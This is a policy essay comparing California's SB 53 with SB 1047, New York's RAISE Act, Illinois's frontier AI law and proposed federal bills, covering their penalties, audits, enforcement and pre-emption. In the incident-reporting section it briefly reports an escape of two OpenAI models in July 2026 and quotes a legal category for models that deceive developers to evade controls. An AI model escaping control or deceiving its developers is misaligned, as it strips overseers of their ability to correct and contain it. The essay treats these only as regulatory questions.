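The final cuts came in amendments of 5 September 2025, six days before the Assembly committee's hearing. They removed outside audits that would have started in 2030, lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They also removed the attorney general's power to update the definition of who is covered, and whistleblower protection for contractors, who include many of the people hired to test models. The committee's staff wrote that the changes answered "opposition concerns". The bill's history fits the pattern of strong early drafts and a weaker later one in the table that separates lobbying from signalling.

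New York also weakened its legislation. The RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 banned the release of models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones. Ha (2025), in *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*, reports that Hochul proposed scaling it back after the technology industry lobbied. She signed the original in December, on the understanding that legislators would amend it in the new year. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026), California's wording then replaced much of the text, though a few of New York's own provisions survived. Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026.

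SB 53's maximum fines are much lower than SB 1047's. For a model whose training compute cost $1 billion, SB 1047 allowed a fine of up to $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for a later one, while SB 53 allows $1 million. A company with $20 billion in yearly sales takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. But SB 1047 allowed its large fines only if a violation had caused harm or an imminent danger. If a document was missing but nobody was endangered, the attorney general could have sought a court order but not a fine. SB 53, though weaker overall, is stricter in this respect because it does fine companies for missing documents.

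### What the governors said

In his veto message, Gavin Newsom raised the classic objection to symbolic laws, familiar from Edelman, against SB 1047, the strongest of the four texts. He wrote that the bill "could give the public a false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might turn out to be as dangerous. He agreed that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", but said that any rules had to rest on evidence.

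Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. SB 53 covers models of the same size and puts its main duties on fewer companies, so his objection that SB 1047 covered only the largest models would apply to it at least as well. By his account, the evidence had changed. After the veto he had convened a working group of academics led by Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, and SB 53 followed its advice on transparency and incident reporting. The group also stressed independent evaluation of companies' safety work, but legislators removed the audits from the bill. The absence of SB 1047's liability provisions probably explains his signature better than the group's report does. The two decisions let Newsom tell the industry that he had stopped the stricter bill and tell everyone else that he had signed the first law of its kind.

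Hochul presented her law as building a common benchmark with California while the federal government lagged behind. JB Pritzker of Illinois was blunter, saying that Congress and the president had been unwilling to act because many of them "are captive to special interests", according to Capitol News Illinois. JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026) reports that he also said the state was now a "national leader in setting guardrails".

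### Describing safety work and showing that it works

The main criticism of SB 53 is that it requires companies to describe their safety work but not to show that the work is effective. The statute requires a framework that "describes how the large frontier developer approaches" ten subjects, including dangerous capabilities, cybersecurity and the use of outside testers, but it sets no minimum for any of them. A company could apparently write that it uses outside testers rarely, or not at all, and still comply. The company must follow its own framework, and the attorney general can fine it if it doesn't.

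This gives companies a reason to promise little. Suppose one company writes that it will test every new model for two months before release, and another that it will test for "an appropriate period". Only the first can be caught breaking its promise, and even that company has little to fear from the fine. If a model earns $200 million a month, skipping the two months of testing is worth $400 million, while the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. A company can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. The wording seems to allow it to loosen a rule, release a model under the looser rule and explain the change a few weeks later.

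The first public dispute under SB 53 was about vague wording in OpenAI's own framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group that had supported the law, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that the framework required. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards did not apply to that model. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

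One reply to the criticism is that disclosure creates evidence. The working group compared AI with tobacco, whose makers knew that smoking caused cancer and hid it for decades. If companies must publish summaries of their risk assessments, they will find it harder to claim later that nobody could have known. According to the committee's analysis, the reports companies already published voluntarily varied widely in detail and depth. The law will therefore probably have the most effect on the companies that used to publish least. Anthropic argued in its letter of support that, without a law, competition would give companies growing reasons to cut back on safety and disclosure, and that a binding rule removes some of that pressure.

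Defenders also say that SB 53 gives people something to sue over, which is only partly right. Only the attorney general can act on a missing report, a false statement or a broken promise, but whistleblowers who suffer retaliation can sue. The law also leaves all existing remedies in place, so a person injured by an AI system could use the company's published framework in an ordinary negligence case. That person would still have to prove that the company had been careless, which SB 1047 would have made easier by defining what care required.

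The third reply, that later laws can build on a modest one, has the best evidence so far. Nine months after Newsom signed SB 53, Illinois restored the outside audits that California had cut. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from making companies document how they manage risk to making them show that their processes work as intended.

Under the version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the Senate passed, an auditor reports whether a company has substantially complied with the law's section on frameworks. The auditor does not have to judge whether the company's framework would prevent a disaster, so a company that promises little and keeps its promises should pass. The company chooses and pays the auditor, although neither may have a financial interest in the other and the fee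 can't depend on the result. Unlike New York City's bias auditors, the auditor is entitled to all the material reasonably needed, including unredacted documents. The state is entitled only to a redacted copy of the report, whereas California's SB 1047 would have let the attorney general see everything on request.

### What the authorities can see

New York and Illinois had taken no enforcement action by early December 2026 because their laws do not take effect until 1 January 2027. The Illinois audits start a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). California's law had been in force for eleven months by then, but the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, does not appear to have announced a penalty under it.

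In California, companies send incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services, which usually deals with earthquakes and wildfires. SB 53 exempts these reports from the state's public records law, along with summaries of risks from models that companies use only internally. The office must produce an anonymised report every year, beginning on 1 January 2027. Until the first one appears, nobody outside the office can tell whether it has received many incident reports or none.

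The three states have equipped their authorities quite differently.

- SB 53 itself gives neither the Office of Emergency Services nor the attorney general any staff or money, though the yearly budget could. SB 1047 would have set up a nine-member board with seats for experts in weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety.
- New York is creating an office inside its Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers and charges them for it. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, notes that the office can write detailed rules. Neither of the other states gives anyone that power over its frontier law.
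- Illinois, in the Senate's version, makes each large developer pay its share of what the law costs to run, as estimated by the state's emergency management agency. A company that doesn't file a yearly disclosure statement faces a fine of $1,000 a day.

Of the American cases, Illinois has the most promising answer to who pays. Its funding, unlike Colorado's, does not depend on legislators staying interested. The fee could still be too low, because the agency sets the estimate and may not know what the job requires.

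These authorities also have an easier job than New York City's consumer department did. Only a handful of companies train models this large and earn this much, and they are well known. If one of them fails to post a framework, any journalist can see that it is missing, whereas an employer without a bias audit may not be covered by the city's law. Breaches of a framework are harder to detect because they would happen inside the company, where only employees and auditors can see them.

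The escape of two OpenAI models in July 2026 shows how much the definitions matter. Under SB 1047, OpenAI would probably have had 72 hours to tell the attorney general, because reportable incidents included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. SB 53 defines a critical safety incident more narrowly. Most of its categories require death, bodily injury or a catastrophe, defined as more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt or more than $1 billion in damage. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A company's lawyers could argue that an escape during an evaluation falls outside this category.

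The shorter deadlines in New York and Illinois don't solve this, because a company only has to meet a deadline if the event counts as an incident. Illinois copied California's definition of an incident word for word, and New York moved towards it. The September 2025 amendments that narrowed some of the categories to cases of actual harm got far less attention than the cut from 15 days to 72 hours, but they probably matter more.

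### Pressure from Washington

While the states were passing these laws, the federal government was trying to stop them. Only Congress or a court applying federal law can pre-empt, or override, a state law. The House of Representatives tried with its ten-year ban in May 2025, but the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 could not cancel state laws by itself. It threatened states with lawsuits and the loss of federal broadband money, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

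Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later, and Illinois passed its law almost unopposed the following spring. The threats evidently did not deter New York or Illinois, though they may have discouraged states that are poorer or more closely allied with the president. Defying Washington may even have earned politicians more credit for these laws, judging by how much Pritzker talked about Congress in his signing speech.

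The usual argument for pre-emption, that companies can't follow fifty different laws, is reasonable for privacy or hiring rules but fits frontier models badly. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds the three laws "substantially harmonized" and calls them a de facto national standard, because a developer will run the same model in those states and everywhere else. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40 per cent of the American AI market, according to Dougherty (2026). This is the Brussels effect on a smaller scale. People in Ohio can read a framework published for California, so a state without its own law loses little.

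The state laws allow for a federal replacement. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and companies can satisfy its incident rules by following equivalent federal rules. Illinois has a similar clause but accepts only federal rules that also require outside audits. Both states bar their cities from regulating frontier developers.

### Blocking a model

None of the state laws allows an official to stop a release, but four federal proposals from late 2026 would. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, described three of them that December in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each of the three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department. The fourth is a confidential draft that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress before Politico published it in October. The Next Web reported on the reaction in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

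| Proposal | Binding duties | Power to block a model | Stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards | Yes | Survive |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Approval before release | Yes, by refusing approval | Survive |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for a model's unintended acts | Yes, and limits on how fast capabilities grow | Survive |
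| Anthropic's leaked bill | Weaker oversight, by evaluators who need no licence | Only if a court accepts that a catastrophe is imminent | Some overridden |

Experience with the Clean Air Act suggests that these powers would work quite differently in practice. Under the FRONTIER Act, an official would have to take the first step against a model without a binding standard to cite. The EPA was in a similar position with hazardous pollutants, and it rarely acted. Under the MONITOR Act, a model stays off the market until an official approves it. Delay would hurt the company, so it would have a strong reason to supply its test results quickly. The danger is that officials, under pressure from impatient companies, would approve whatever they are given.

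Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to find the danger and then convince a judge that it is imminent. Few catastrophic risks look imminent before a model is released. For example, if a model could help someone make a pathogen, the danger is that an unknown person may use it to do so next year. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill then before Congress. Anthropic said the draft's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it.

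No proposal is close to becoming law. The bills will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again. For now they are position taking or, more generously, preparation for the next Congress, which Democrats will control but whose bills President Trump can still veto. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican supporter, and most of its measures would start only after 18 months. The bills do at least give voters and companies specific proposals to compare, and in 1970 that kind of comparison made the law stricter.

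### Weak laws and incumbents

Critics accuse AI companies of supporting weak laws to prevent strong ones, and of wanting strong laws because rules keep out smaller rivals. These can't both be the main motive. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, made the second accusation in the Axios article *AI leaders beg* in December 2026, calling it "regulatory capture". He was responding to a plan by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block risky training.

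There is decent evidence for the first charge. Anthropic told the California committee that it liked SB 53 for using disclosure rather than "the prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts", and that the law would formalise what it and many others already did. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024. Anthropic's public calls for strict federal rules are hard to reconcile with its leaked draft. But according to the Daily Herald, both companies supported the Illinois bill, which required audits that no other state did. If they were only defending the weakest available law, they would have fought the audits, as industry groups had done in California. They may have expected that an audit of their own promises would be a small burden, or that supporting it would earn goodwill in Washington. A company can also believe that regulation is needed and still prefer the version that burdens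 it least.

The second charge, that incumbents use regulation to shut out newcomers, depends on how a law treats small companies. If an audit costs $5 million a year, it takes 1 per cent of revenue from a company that earns $500 million but only a hundredth of a per cent from one that earns $50 billion, so a fixed requirement is a much greater burden on the smaller company. The state laws largely avoid this problem by exempting companies with revenue below $500 million from the main duties. In California, trade associations complained about that exemption, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that a small developer can build a powerful model. They were right about the risk, but a complaint that the law spared newcomers is hard to reconcile with a plan by incumbents to shut them out.

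Approval before release would be a more serious barrier. A newcomer with a single product can't wait three months for a licence the way a large company can while it earns money from its last model. The charge of regulatory capture is therefore stronger against the MONITOR Act than against any law now on the books, and it would be strongest if Congress set no revenue threshold. But approval could still be necessary. Drug licensing also favours large firms, and few people would abolish it for that reason.
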